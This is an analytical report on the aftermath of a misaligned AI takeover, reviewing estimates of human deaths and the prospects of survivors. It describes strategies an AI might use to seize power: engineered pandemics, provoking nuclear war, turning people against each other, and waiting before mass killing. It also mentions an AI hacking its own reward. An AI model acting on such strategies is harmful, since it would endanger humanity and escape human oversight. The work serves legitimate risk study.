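Waste heat has almost no effect on the climate today. Balbi and Lingam put it at 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 for the greenhouse gases people have added to the air. In the first decades of an industrial expansion, carbon dioxide could therefore do more harm than waste heat. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold, while coal and gas could power growth for much longer. An economy that gave them up for solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years than one to double in size. People might accept that delay to protect the climate, but a misaligned AI would accept it only if climate damage interfered with its own goals.

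If energy use grew by 25 per cent a year, it would reach 100 times today's level in about 21 years. Supplying all of it with solar panels that turn a fifth of the light into electricity would take about 30 million square kilometres, roughly the area of Africa, even without clouds. The waste heat would warm the planet by only a degree or two, so panels could cover forests and farmland before the heat became dangerous. Nuclear plants would need much less land.

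Mining is only about 1 per cent of output in Binder's tables, and he argues that there are enough minerals for an economy far larger than today's. He is probably right that a shortage of ore would not stop growth. But mining's low cost to the miner is a poor measure of its effect on rivers and soil. When extraction doubles every three years, each three-year period takes about as much out of the ground as all the years before it. Recycling can do little to reduce this while the economy is growing so fast, because most of the metal in use is only a few years old and still in working machines.

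Today, pollution harms industry as well as nature, since sick workers produce less and neighbours complain to regulators. Robots do not need clean air or fertile soil. Growiec and Prettner consider an AI whose goals cover some of what people need but omit something vital, such as fresh water or a survivable air temperature. Supplying it would use resources without advancing the AI's goals, so the AI would supply as little as possible. The same applies to the whole biosphere unless an AI values it or needs it for something. How many people could survive such changes depends partly on whether the AI chose to protect them.

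### Expansion into space

Waste heat would give an expanding AI a good reason to move its industry off Earth. The Sun emits about two billion times as much energy as reaches this planet. If energy use grew by 25 per cent a year from today's level, it would match the Sun's whole output in about 137 years, so an economy that began this expansion in 2060 could in principle reach that point before 2200.

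In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Armstrong and Sandberg, then at Oxford University, examine how easily a civilisation could spread between galaxies. They assume that people will eventually be able to build anything that nature has built, including things that copy themselves, and that any task can be automated.

"Eternity in Six Hours" describes a plan to take Mercury apart, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface. The panels would power machines that dig up rock and turn it into mirrors and generators. Launchers would put these into orbit around the Sun, where they would collect power for more digging. The plan assumes that each round takes five years, that only a tenth of the energy goes into lifting material, and that half the planet is unusable. Even so, growth would be fast enough to take Mercury apart in 31 years, with most of the mass removed in the last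 four. The result would be a Dyson swarm, a cloud of collectors that captures a large part of the Sun's light.

The swarm would then power launchers that fire small probes at other galaxies. Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that can build copies of itself and anything else it has plans for, and a rocket to slow it down on arrival. Armstrong and Sandberg considered three speeds:

| Speed (share of light speed) | Rocket for slowing down | Mass at launch | Galaxies eventually in reach | Distance in 300 years |
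|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 150 light years |
| 80% | Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 240 light years |
| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 297 light years |

Launching probes at every galaxy in reach would take at most six hours of the swarm's power. That figure depends heavily on the weight of the replicator, which Armstrong and Sandberg assume is 30 grams. They also give a cautious upper limit of 500 tonnes, based on a design from 1980. At that weight, the fusion launches would take 11,400 years. They regard their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest. At 99 per cent of light speed, a dust grain too small to see could hit a probe with the force of a grenade.

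Other galaxies are irrelevant for the period to 2300, because the nearest large one is about 2.5 million light years away. If an AI took power in 2060, spent 40 years building the swarm and launched its first probes in 2100, they could travel at most 198 light years by 2300, or 100 light years at the lowest speed. That range contains many thousands of stars, out of about 250 billion in the Milky Way. Dust is much denser between stars than between galaxies, so the higher speeds are least certain on these shorter journeys. By 2300 nearly all of the AI's industry would probably still be in the solar system.

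In 2021, the economist Robin Hanson and three co-authors modelled "grabby" civilisations, which keep expanding and prevent new civilisations from arising in the space they fill. The model's three parameters are how often such civilisations appear, how steeply the chance of one appearing rises with time, and how fast they spread. Hanson and his colleagues chose values that fit the timing of life's history on Earth and the absence of visible aliens, and estimated that a civilisation expanding from Earth would meet another in roughly 200 million to two billion years. The estimate rests on a single inhabited planet, but even if it is a thousand times too long, an AI that began to expand this century would not meet another such civilisation before 2300.

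### Goals that give no reason to expand

An AI that could do all of this might not want to. Growiec and Prettner tie the drive for resources to open-ended goals, where more is always better, but several kinds of goal are not open-ended. An AI might want something it could finish with today's industry and not care about any remaining doubt that it had succeeded, unlike Bostrom's paperclip-maker, which keeps checking. It might care only about the next ten years, in which case a star 100 light years away would be worthless to it. It might dislike large changes to the world, or want to preserve things as they are.

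Growiec and Prettner describe another possibility, in which an AI alters itself to get unlimited reward without doing anything. Such a system might stop working. If the economy already depended on it, industry would shrink, and people would have to rebuild with whatever skills they still had.

Armstrong and Sandberg doubt that a lack of desire would stop a civilisation from expanding. People want different things, and a single determined group could launch the probes with few resources. A government with no use for other galaxies might still send "police probes" to stop dissidents from settling there, or to get there before anyone else. These arguments are persuasive for a society with many factions. A single AI in full control would have no factions to contain, but it might expand as a precaution against aliens, or against a future rival built by people it had left alone.

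An AI that wanted only to protect itself would not need much industry. It could build enough sensors, weapons and spare computers and then stop, perhaps while its industry was still small enough for Earth's climate to tolerate. Industrial expansion is still the more likely result of a takeover, because so many goals are open-ended.

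## How many people would survive a takeover

An AI that could build enough industry to overheat Earth could also build shelters for the people living there. Whether anyone survived a takeover would therefore depend on the AI's goals and methods as well as its power. Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) is one of the few attempts to work through this step by step. Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI takes over, human extinction is about 25 per cent likely and about 50 per cent of the people now alive will die.

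The second figure is an average over many possible futures, and few of them may have a death toll close to half. Both figures are judgements, and Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. The notes are still useful because he estimates each cause of death separately, so anyone who disagrees with one estimate can replace it and see how much the total changes.

### What the estimate counts

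Greenblatt considers takeovers in which misaligned AIs seize effectively all power. He leaves out cases where they gain it by paying or trading with people and mostly keep their side of the deals, which excludes some gradual takeovers. An AI that people had willingly given power would have less need to kill for it, so his estimate of deaths is probably too high for a gradual takeover.

He counts humanity as extinct if a takeover causes every human to die within 300 years. For a takeover in 2060, that period ends in 2360, 60 years after the end of a projection to 2300. Those extra years add little to the chance of extinction if industry grows by about 25 per cent a year, because the worst danger would then come within decades.

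His definition of death is broader than usual and includes altering people without their consent so drastically that they become someone else, for example by rewiring their brains to adore the AI. It also includes uploading people, which means scanning their brains and running them as software, if they would still object after thinking it over. Uploads that people accept do not count as deaths, so everyone could survive by this definition even if no biological humans remained.

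### Killing to gain or keep power

An AI might kill people to make its takeover more likely to succeed. Greenblatt thinks the death toll could range from almost nobody to most of humanity, and that weaker AIs would tend to kill more. A system far stronger than everyone else could simply disarm people, but one with a small advantage would have to guard against missiles, sabotage or a rival AI, and might start a pandemic to do so. Failed attempts by other systems could also kill many people before any AI succeeded.

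In worlds where industrial expansion doesn't kill everyone, he guesses that this cause would kill about 25 per cent of people on average, with a 5 per cent chance of extinction.

In the comments under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt says that the history of coups moderately persuaded him not to give a higher estimate of fatalities, because coups usually kill a small share of a country's people. A reader objected that coup leaders want subjects to rule, whereas an AI would not need any. Greenblatt replied that rulers who live off minerals need very few citizens either, and that indiscriminate killing rarely helps a coup. The reader's argument is stronger, because even a ruler with vast mineral wealth needs soldiers, miners and foreign buyers, while an AI with enough robots would need none of them.

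Another reader suggested that an AI could trick the nuclear powers into attacking each other and then rebuild with robots. Greenblatt guesses that a large nuclear war would kill less than a quarter of humanity. The war would also wreck power grids and factories the AI needs, so the plan makes most sense for an AI that is afraid of losing to a rival.

An AI might do better to wait than to kill many people early in a takeover. Greenblatt points out that in *AI 2027* the killing at the end made almost no difference to the AI's prospects, and that mass killing earlier would have risked a stronger human response while the AI was steadily gaining power anyway.

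### Industrial expansion and the price of sparing people

Greenblatt expects that if an AI had no reason to keep people alive, its industry would kill everyone, perhaps by boiling the oceans or by using up the biosphere for energy and materials. But he thinks the AI would lose very little by avoiding this. It could expand at full speed until it could build shelters, slow down while it moved people into them, and then carry on. He estimates that this would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

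A delay has a cost because the universe is expanding, which carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. A probe that left today at almost the speed of light could eventually reach places that are now up to about 16 billion light years away. That distance shrinks by roughly one light year every year, and volume depends on the cube of distance, so

share of reachable space lost per year ≈ 3 / 16,000,000,000

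This is about one part in five billion for a year's delay, and one part in 64 billion for a month's. Both figures are consistent with Greenblatt's estimate that sparing people would require giving up well under a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually use.

| What the AI does | Greenblatt's estimate of the cost |
|---|---|
| Keeps people in shelters while it ruins the surface | Probably under a month's delay |
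| Leaves Earth habitable and expands mainly in space | Probably under a year's delay, and under three years at most |
| Keeps people only as uploads | Perhaps a trillionth of eventual resources |

Even a very slight concern for people would therefore be enough for an AI to spare them, provided that it acted on that concern. Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI would care at least this much at about 85 per cent. The concern could come from training, since AI systems learn from human writing and developers reward them for treating people well. It could also come from trade, since an AI might keep people alive because it expected to meet aliens who would pay for them.

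The trade might even be "acausal", a speculative idea from decision theory in which parties that can never communicate still cooperate because each can predict what the other would do in return. When a reader asked how much of this optimism came from each source, Greenblatt attributed perhaps 60 per cent to trade, which depends on beings that nobody has ever detected, and 40 per cent to the AI's own concern.

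An AI that cared slightly about people might still not act on that concern. It might be so impatient that a month's delay mattered a great deal. It might be racing other AIs and could lose a large share of everything to them if it paused for a month. Or it might never get round to saving people, much as companies neglect cheap, worthy tasks unrelated to their business. Greenblatt puts the combined probability of all such failures at about 20 per cent.

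The chance that the AI cares slightly about people, and that this is enough, is then 0.85 × 0.80, or 68 per cent. He also gives a 30 per cent chance that the AI cares enough to spend over a thousandth of its resources on people. That would overcome most of the obstacles, so he lowers the failure rate from 20 to 15 per cent, which raises the result to 72 per cent. The possibility that an AI might not want rapid expansion at all raises the result slightly further. That leaves about a 25 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

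### Goals that concern people directly

People appear throughout the material that AI systems learn from, so an AI could acquire goals about people in particular. For example, if training had rewarded it for pleasing its users, it might want a world full of pleased users and alter people's brains to get one. It might also harm people to threaten someone who cared about them, which Greenblatt notes could be worse for the victims than death.

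He guesses that such goals add an 8 per cent chance of many deaths and a 4 per cent chance of extinction. He keeps the figures low because he expects an AI that reflected on its goals to settle on something less specific than the condition of the people who happened to be alive. This is hard to assess, because an AI that had kept an odd goal throughout its training might also keep it through reflection.

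### The arithmetic

Each cause removes some of the worlds in which humanity survives, and in the remaining worlds some people still die. On average, the share of people who survive is

survivors = (1 − *e*)(1 − *g*)(1 − *t*)(1 − *d*)

Here *e*, *g* and *t* are the chances of extinction from industrial expansion, from goals about people and from the takeover itself, and *d* is the average share of people who die in worlds without extinction. With Greenblatt's figures this gives

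0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 × 0.65 = 0.50

The first three factors multiply to 0.775, so the probability of extinction is 22 or 23 per cent. Adding 15, 4 and 5 instead gives 24 per cent. Greenblatt rounds this to 25, then adds the deaths in the other 75 per cent of worlds, which are 0.75 × 0.35, or about another 25 per cent of people.

He does not explain where the 35 per cent comes from, but his other guesses lead to nearly the same number. In worlds without extinction, they imply that industrial expansion kills about 16 per cent of people and the takeover about 21 per cent. The AI's goals about people kill about 3 per cent, if "many deaths" means three-quarters of humanity. A survivor has to escape all three, so the share who survive is 0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97, or about 64 per cent, which leaves about 36 per cent dead.

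The table changes one number at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Chance of extinction | Average share who die |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 50% |
| Extinction from expansion falls from 15% to 5% | 13% | 44% |
| Extinction from expansion rises from 15% to 30% | 36% | 59% |
| Extinction from expansion rises from 15% to 90% | 91% | 94% |
| Extinction from goals about people rises from 4% to 8% | 26% | 52% |
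| Extinction from the takeover rises from 5% to 25% | 39% | 60% |
| Deaths in other worlds fall from 35% to 10% | 22% | 30% |
| Deaths in other worlds rise from 35% to 60% | 22% | 69% |

Doubling the risk from goals about people hardly matters. The risk from industrial expansion matters most, because people's estimates of it differ so widely. A commenter on Greenblatt's post found the reasoning sound but could not put the chance of slight concern above 10 to 15 per cent. If it is 12.5 per cent and the same fifth of cases fail, people are protected in only 10 per cent of worlds. If we ignore AIs that don't expand, this corresponds to the 90 per cent row, where almost everyone dies.

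Several of the numbers would change together. An AI that cared nothing for people would be more willing to kill them both during the takeover and afterwards, so the table understates the effect of changing the assumption about how much the AI cares for people.

In a later comment under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt raised the chance that expansion kills most people from 25 to about 35 per cent, and put the chance of "something which is effectively like extinction" at about 25 per cent. If this last figure replaces the 15 per cent in the calculation, the chance of extinction becomes about 32 per cent and the average share of people who die rises to about 56 per cent.

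In the same comment, he gives a 35 per cent chance that an AI would care enough by itself, although in another he puts it at roughly 50 per cent. He also gives a 75 per cent chance that trade would provide the incentive, assuming that the AI takes such trades seriously and nobody offers more for a different outcome. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84 per cent, close to his original 85. But he accepts that they are linked, and the AI might not take such trades seriously, so the combined chance should be lower.

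### The case for near-certain extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would wipe out humanity. In an online supplement, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. They don't claim certainty, and compare the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a doctor might conceivably save him.

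In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that sparing people would take few of an AI's resources. They calculate that eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts to stay alive, at 100 watts each, which is about 4 per cent of the energy the world uses now and an insignificant fraction of the Sun's output. But they say an AI would spend this energy on people only if it preferred that to every other use. Similarly, very few people feed sugar to the nearest anthill, though most easily could.

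Yudkowsky and Soares also describe practical difficulties in keeping Earth habitable. The AI would start on Earth, where the oceans could cool its computers and the ground could provide material for probes. If it later surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, very little sunlight would reach Earth unless it left a gap. Collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than Earth, so the gap would have to keep moving, and heat from the collectors could still overheat the planet unless the AI directed it elsewhere. They think an AI could probably solve these problems, but that doing so would take effort.

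In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky compares leaving Earth its sunlight to giving away money. Earth receives a share of the Sun's light equivalent to $77 of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, and Arnault will not send you $77 just because you ask.

This shows that an AI would not necessarily spare people just because doing so took few of its resources, which Greenblatt accepts. The comparison is a less convincing guide to what an AI with some concern for people would do. Arnault can refuse a stranger because the stranger will be fine without the money and because millions of others could make the same request. It would be much more surprising if he let someone die in front of him to save $77. Some years earlier, Paul Christiano made the related point to Soares that a trillionth of everything humanity produces is about $100 a year,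 and that people willingly spend far more than that on protecting nature and many other causes that do not benefit them.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AIs will acquire preferences from everything their training data mentions. They suspect that picking up preferences this way is a human habit connected with peer pressure and life in tribes. Even if AIs did acquire such preferences, they argue, each would affect the others. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, if they had the technology. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might similarly "improve" it.

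They add that an AI could care about people in many wrong ways. If it wanted "free people getting what they want", it might grant every wish, including someone's wish for everyone to die. It might decide that all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals on Earth. Or it might enforce the moral views of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.

These examples are better evidence that survivors would live badly than that no one would survive. People living under an AI that enforced the morality of the 2020s would count as survivors in a population projection. People whom an AI had altered might not, depending on how drastic the changes were.

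Soares also replied to Greenblatt, who copied the reply into the comments under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. Soares welcomed their agreement that a rogue superintelligence would permanently ruin the future and leave humans as something like zoo animals at best. But he argued that any weak preference the AI had about humans would probably become distorted, and that existing people were unlikely to satisfy it best.

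He thought trade was too specific an outcome to deserve a probability above 50 per cent. He also expected most versions of it to include a step that ordinary people would call death, such as storing copies of their minds and selling them to aliens billions of years later. He was happy to acknowledge the possibility but did not think a warning about AI had to mention it.

Soares's suspicion about trade seems right. Trade would keep people alive in the ordinary sense only if some distant party cared about humans, preferred them living rather than stored, and outbid everyone who wanted something else. The AI would also have to believe all this before it had met anyone. Greenblatt can answer that only one such party is needed among a possibly enormous number, but that number is unknown.

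### Whether slight concern would be outweighed

The sharpest disagreement is over what it means for an AI to care slightly about people. A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argued that an AI that valued people a little and something else a lot might spend nothing on people, however much it had. Similarly, someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents will buy only peaches, unless they get tired of them, rather than spend 1 per cent of their fruit budget on apples.

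Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of concern, in which an AI might be willing to devote a billionth of its resources to people however rich it became. The amount it would give up for them would then grow with its wealth. If it were willing to give up only a fixed amount, a richer AI could spare people more easily, but doing so would also mean giving up more in absolute terms.

A month's delay loses one part in 64 billion of the reachable universe. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that about four billion galaxies are reachable, so even this small fraction is about a sixteenth of a galaxy, or about 15 billion stars if the galaxies resemble the Milky Way.

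Another reader's comment on Greenblatt's post describes an AI that loses one unit of value for every person who dies and gains 1,000 units from every star it uses. It would lose eight billion units if all eight billion people died, so it would give up the Sun, worth 1,000 units, to save them. But it would lose 15 trillion units, nearly 2,000 times as much, by delaying a month, so it would let everyone die instead. An AI that set aside a billionth of its resources for people would easily accept the same delay.

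People compare prices and buy what they like best, but many also give a steady share of their income to charity. Greenblatt thinks few people would kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy, and he considers it plausible that training would give an AI a similar respect for those who already exist. His critics answer that human kindness evolved in small groups whose members dealt with each other repeatedly, and that an AI's training is quite different.

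The slight concern for humans that Greenblatt describes might also fail to protect them if the AI cared slightly about too many other things. An AI that gave a billionth of its resources to each such thing could care about humans, whales, gold monuments, prime numbers and a billion other things. It would not have enough resources for all of them, so it would have to drop some. People would be safer if the list were short or if they ranked near the top.

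Nobody knows which kind of concern training would produce. Current language models often behave kindly, but never in a situation where kindness meant giving up a galaxy's resources. This uncertainty makes it hard to justify confidence in either direction, including Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty that everyone would die.

### Few deaths or almost everyone

In a 2026 response to Greenblatt, the researcher John Clark Levin argues that superhuman AI would probably kill either relatively few people or everyone.

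Levin expects people to fight back, for example by attacking an AI's factories if they threatened to boil the oceans. People would either win early or become such a nuisance that the AI exterminated them. He also argues that defences tend to hold until they suddenly collapse. In a pandemic, hospitals keep the death rate down, but it can jump more than tenfold once they are full and drug factories have closed. Similarly, an army can protect civilians from a massacre until it loses.

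Third, Levin compares AI takeovers to airliner accidents. Most accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because only a small range of speeds and angles produces a crash that kills about half the passengers. Levin thinks that an AI's power and intentions would similarly have to fall within a narrow range for it to kill half of humanity. He adds that a misaligned AI might be irrational, and might kill people even when this greatly harms its own interests, instead of calmly weighing what it would gain and lose.

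The argument about resistance makes sense if people can still hurt the AI. It is weaker if the AI has already disarmed them, because it could then put them in shelters whether they fought or not. The airliner comparison is suggestive at most. Passengers in a crash all experience much the same impact, but eight billion people live in very different places, and a pandemic or a war can stop after killing a third of them.

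Levin gives these probabilities for superhuman AI in general:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Extinction, or a tiny group kept as if in a zoo | 29% |
| Between 1% and 99% of people killed | 8% |
| Less than 1% of people killed | 63% |

They do not assume a takeover, so the 29 per cent is not comparable with Greenblatt's 25. Levin separately says that if a takeover happens, about 89 per cent of people die on average. That number follows from the table if takeovers make up exactly the first two rows, with a combined probability of 37 per cent, and the middle row kills half of humanity on average:

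(29 × 1 + 8 × 0.5) / 37 = 0.89

On this reading, the probability of extinction or near-extinction after a takeover is 29/37, or 78 per cent. That is about three times Greenblatt's figure, although Levin's figure includes worlds where a few people survive as captives.

The calculation also omits takeovers that kill almost nobody, because they would fall in the third row, which it treats as worlds without a takeover. If such takeovers made up 10 of that row's 63 percentage points, the average share of people who die after a takeover would fall from 89 to 70 per cent. A takeover in which people gradually handed power to an AI might well be of this kind. Levin's general point still stands, because planners would want to know whether an average of 50 per cent came mostly from extreme outcomes.

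### The difficulty of killing everyone

Even a pathogen that killed 9,999 of every 10,000 people would leave about 800,000 alive, scattered around the world. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examined this problem with colleagues and argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that extinction would be harder to cause than many people suppose. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, they found that AI could possibly cause extinction, though it would be extremely difficult, that nuclear war and climate change are unlikely to do so, and that pandemics are a greater threat.

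The difficulty of killing everyone matters most when an AI kills to win a conflict. An AI that wanted to stop human resistance would gain little from hunting down the last families on remote islands, who could not threaten it. This supports Greenblatt's low figure of 5 per cent for extinction from the takeover itself. But billions of people live within reach of a pandemic or a war and could still die.

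Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that works on threats to humanity's survival, replied that Vermeer's argument is no longer persuasive once an AI is in control. The AI could order one part of the population to kill another, or have a few people make weapons under a false pretext. Past genocides required no advanced technology. The AI would also have no reason to hurry. If one method left 800,000 people alive, it could try another a year later, and more after that.

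Time makes deliberate extermination easier, but the AI would still have to want the last survivors dead. Industrial expansion could kill them even if it didn't. If waste heat warmed the planet by 40°C, an island would be no safer than a city. The RAND findings about climate change therefore offer little reassurance about warming on that scale.

An AI that still needed people to run its mines, chip factories and power stations would also have a practical reason not to kill everyone too soon. AI Impacts argues that an AI could not safely assume, without testing, that it could replace them. Even robots with hands as good as human ones would have to learn each job, and a mistake in one essential factory could eventually shut down the AI. It would first have to test every step of its supply chain without human help. Once the robots had passed those tests, the AI would no longer need people, and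 their survival would depend on whether it wanted them alive.

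## Human life under lasting AI rule

People who survived a takeover might live in a reserve, draw an income from shares in the AI economy, or carry on much as they do now. The physicist Max Tegmark described 12 futures for humans and superintelligent AI in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, and *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises each in a sentence or two.

In seven of the twelve scenarios, people do not live under AI rule. In three of these, nobody builds superintelligence, because a surveillance state bans the research, society gives up modern technology, or humanity destroys itself first. In two others, people confine the AI and use it, or share all property with cyborgs and uploads. In the last two, AI replaces humanity, either by force or so gently that people see the machines as worthy descendants. The table covers the other five scenarios. Conn does not state what people own or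 why the AI tolerates them, so the columns on those points are partly inference.

| Scenario | Share of resources people hold | Freedom within it | Why the AI tolerates people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zookeeper | Tiny | Little | It wants some humans to exist |
| Benevolent dictator | Whatever the AI allots | Strict rules that most people welcome | It wants society to run well |
| Protector god | Possibly large | People feel in control | It wants people to be happy |
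| Gatekeeper | Possibly most of today's economy | Wide, but nobody may build a superintelligence | People do not obstruct its one aim |
| Libertarian utopia | Whatever they own | Wide | Property law protects both sides |

Some of these AIs could be doing exactly what their builders wanted, in which case they would not be misaligned.

If a takeover happened in 2060, some people would still remember human government 50 years later. After 300 years, about ten generations would have grown up without it.

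### Whether agents with different goals leave each other alone

Animals, companies and criminal gangs often have conflicting goals, yet one side seldom wipes out the other. Fighting takes a lot of resources, especially against a desperate opponent. In Ethiopia, wolves walk among gelada monkeys without attacking their young, apparently because the monkeys make rodents easier to find. People keep bees for pollination, avoid jellyfish and ignore plankton. On this argument, a misaligned AI would probably cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them. Greater power would make all of these options easier for it, as well as killing people.

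In each of these examples, the stronger side either needs the weaker one or does not want what it has. That need can end, as it did for horses in the United States. Their number fell by more than four-fifths in the half-century after cars and tractors began to replace them, and people now keep most of the remaining horses for pleasure. Jellyfish are safe partly because nobody wants to farm the open sea. Forest animals have done worse because farmers wanted the land, though the farmers mostly had nothing against the animals. An AI that was expanding its industry would want land and energy, and it could not use the land people lived on if it avoided them. The argument is much stronger for an AI that has modest goals or has already moved its industry into space.

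Conquered peoples are a closer comparison than plankton for humans under AI rule. Guive Assadi points out in *The case for AI property rights* that conquerors seldom took everything. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands under British rule, and neither the Mongols nor the conquistadors seized all the property of the people they defeated. He considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which taking everything benefited the conquerors. Europeans killed many of the islanders in a short war in the nineteenth century and sent the rest to a penal colony. Descendants of the islanders still live in Tasmania, though Assadi writes that the islanders died out.

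Much of the difference between these cases comes from the need for labour. The British in India and the Spanish in Mexico needed millions of local people to farm, pay taxes and fight. Settlers in Tasmania wanted grazing land and had little use for the people already living there. An AI with enough robots would likewise have little use for humans.

The Cherokee had treaties with the US government and had taken up the kind of farming it encouraged, but Andrew Jackson's administration removed them anyway. Assadi blames racist ideology and the government's inability to keep settlers off Cherokee land. He argues that the removal was also a mistake, because it made other tribes distrust American offers and so prolonged costly wars. Even if he is right, the Cherokee still lost their land, so a weaker group cannot rely on a stronger one to recognize the stronger group's own long-term interests.

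### A small protected population

In Conn's summary of Tegmark's zookeeper scenario, an all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who "feel treated like zoo animals and lament their fate". Conn gives no further detail, so what follows about such a population is inference.

The AI would decide how many people there were. If a population of 10,000 doubled every 25 years, as the settler population of colonial North America roughly did, it would reach 40,000 after 50 years and about 41 million after 300. The AI would have to keep enlarging the reserve or limit births. Its quota would therefore be a better guide to the future population than how many children people wanted.

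Inbreeding would be a smaller problem than it might seem. If N adults have children in each generation, the share of the group's genetic variety that remains after *t* generations is about

(1 − 1/2N)^t

With 1,000 parents in each generation, more than 99 per cent would remain after ten generations. With only 50, about 90 per cent would.

Knowledge would be harder to preserve. Ten thousand people could not speak the world's 7,000 or so languages, staff a chip factory or fill every medical specialty. After 50 years, old people could still teach their former trades, but after 300, surgery or shipbuilding might exist only in archives unless the AI wanted people to keep practising. Assadi describes a similar loss of skills in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia about 12,000 years ago. Its people gradually lost most of their technology, though anthropologists dispute the claim that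 they even forgot how to make fire. People in a reserve with a good library would forget facts more slowly, but they could not learn heart surgery from books alone.

Residents might cook, garden, make things and elect a council to settle quarrels, but the council could not change the boundary of the reserve or the number of births. The first generation might resent these limits bitterly. By the tenth, people might find them normal, and whether they were unhappy about their situation could depend largely on what the AI let them read about the past.

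### Owners and pensioners

Most retired people are never robbed, even though they live among stronger and more productive workers. Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law to Values*, thinks humans could live in the same way among far more capable machines. He argues that someone choosing a country to retire to should worry more about whether its people respect property than about whether they share the retiree's values. If machines used the same laws to keep the peace among themselves and with humans, they would have a reason to preserve those laws. Human savings could then buy a "comfortable if not central place" in a very rich world.

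Hanson later made a similar argument about computer emulations of human brains. In the passage Econlib quotes, he hopes emulations would spare ordinary humans if the two groups shared legal and financial systems and the emulations kept many social ties to humans. Those ties could include family, such as a human sister, which a machine that had never been human would not have.

Assadi argues that shared law might protect even people who produce nothing. Alaska contains about a trillion dollars of wealth, excluding federal property, and the other 49 states could easily take it. He thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody's property would then feel safe, and people would stop working and investing. AIs that owned property would have the same reason to leave human owners alone. The protection would fail if a single AI surpassed everyone else, if AIs could coordinate perfectly, or if they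 agreed to respect only each other's property. A self-reinforcing explosion in AI software might produce such a single AI, but Assadi puts the chance of such an explosion at only 5 to 10 per cent.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* considers when theft would pay. At first glance, an AI would take someone's property if it was worth more, after the cost of stealing it, than whatever the owner would produce with it. Suppose that people no longer produce anything and that stealing from them is easy. Only Assadi's loss of trust then protects them, and taking everything pays if

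s > d × (1 − s)

Here *s* is the share of all wealth that people own, and *d* is the share of their own wealth that AIs would expect to lose because theft had made property less secure. If people owned half of all wealth, the AIs would gain from theft unless they expected to lose everything they had. If people owned a tenth, an expected loss of about 11 per cent would deter the AIs, and if people owned a thousandth, about 0.1 per cent would be enough. This simple calculation suggests that human property would be most at risk early on, while people still owned a lot, and safer once their share was too small to make up for the AIs' expected losses.

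The expected loss could be small, however, if everyone understood that only one group was in danger. In the 1530s the English Crown took the monasteries' land, some of which they had held for centuries, and sold much of it to other landowners. The buyers still valued property and vigorously defended their new titles. "Human" would be an even clearer category than "monastery". Assadi replies that most natural divisions between groups never lead to wars of extermination, and that AIs working in mixed organisations with people might not think of themselves as one side. That is plausible during a slow transition, but it would remain so only if the organisations stayed mixed after people had stopped being useful in them.

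Kulveit's more basic objection, in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026), is that a property right is often a row in a database run by a state or company, and has force because the state can use violence to uphold it. After a takeover, AI would control both the database and the police. It could also take wealth by changing the law rather than openly stealing it. For example, an annual tax of 1 per cent on human wealth would leave 61 per cent after 50 years and 5 per cent after 300, if that wealth did not otherwise grow.

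People would be safer if AIs wanted something from them. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that under present law humans and AIs are likely to face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by destroying or permanently disempowering the other, even though both would prefer peace. These illustrative numbers show why, with the human result first in each pair:

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
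|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and bring lawsuits. If this allowed trade worth 4 to each side, mutual peace would be worth 7, and neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful partner. The two sides could still go to war if they did not trust each other.

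The remedy depends on the AI continuing to gain from trade. If people had nothing to sell, its payoff would fall from 7 back to 3, and it would again do better by attacking. Restrepo (2025) finds that once computers can do all economically valuable work, wages converge to the cost of the computing that would replace each worker, and labour's share of national income tends to zero. In a discussion under the forum post *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein suggest that people might still have a comparative advantage in some goods. A party that is worse at making everything can still sell the goods that the better party would have to give up the most to make itself.

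Kulveit accepts the principle but points out that an AI gives up very little by doing a task itself, because it can start another copy of itself. He imagines human labour selling for one ten-thousandth of the minimum wage, which in the United States would be less than a tenth of a cent an hour. Trade would still be possible in theory, but the cost of arranging it would exceed the wage.

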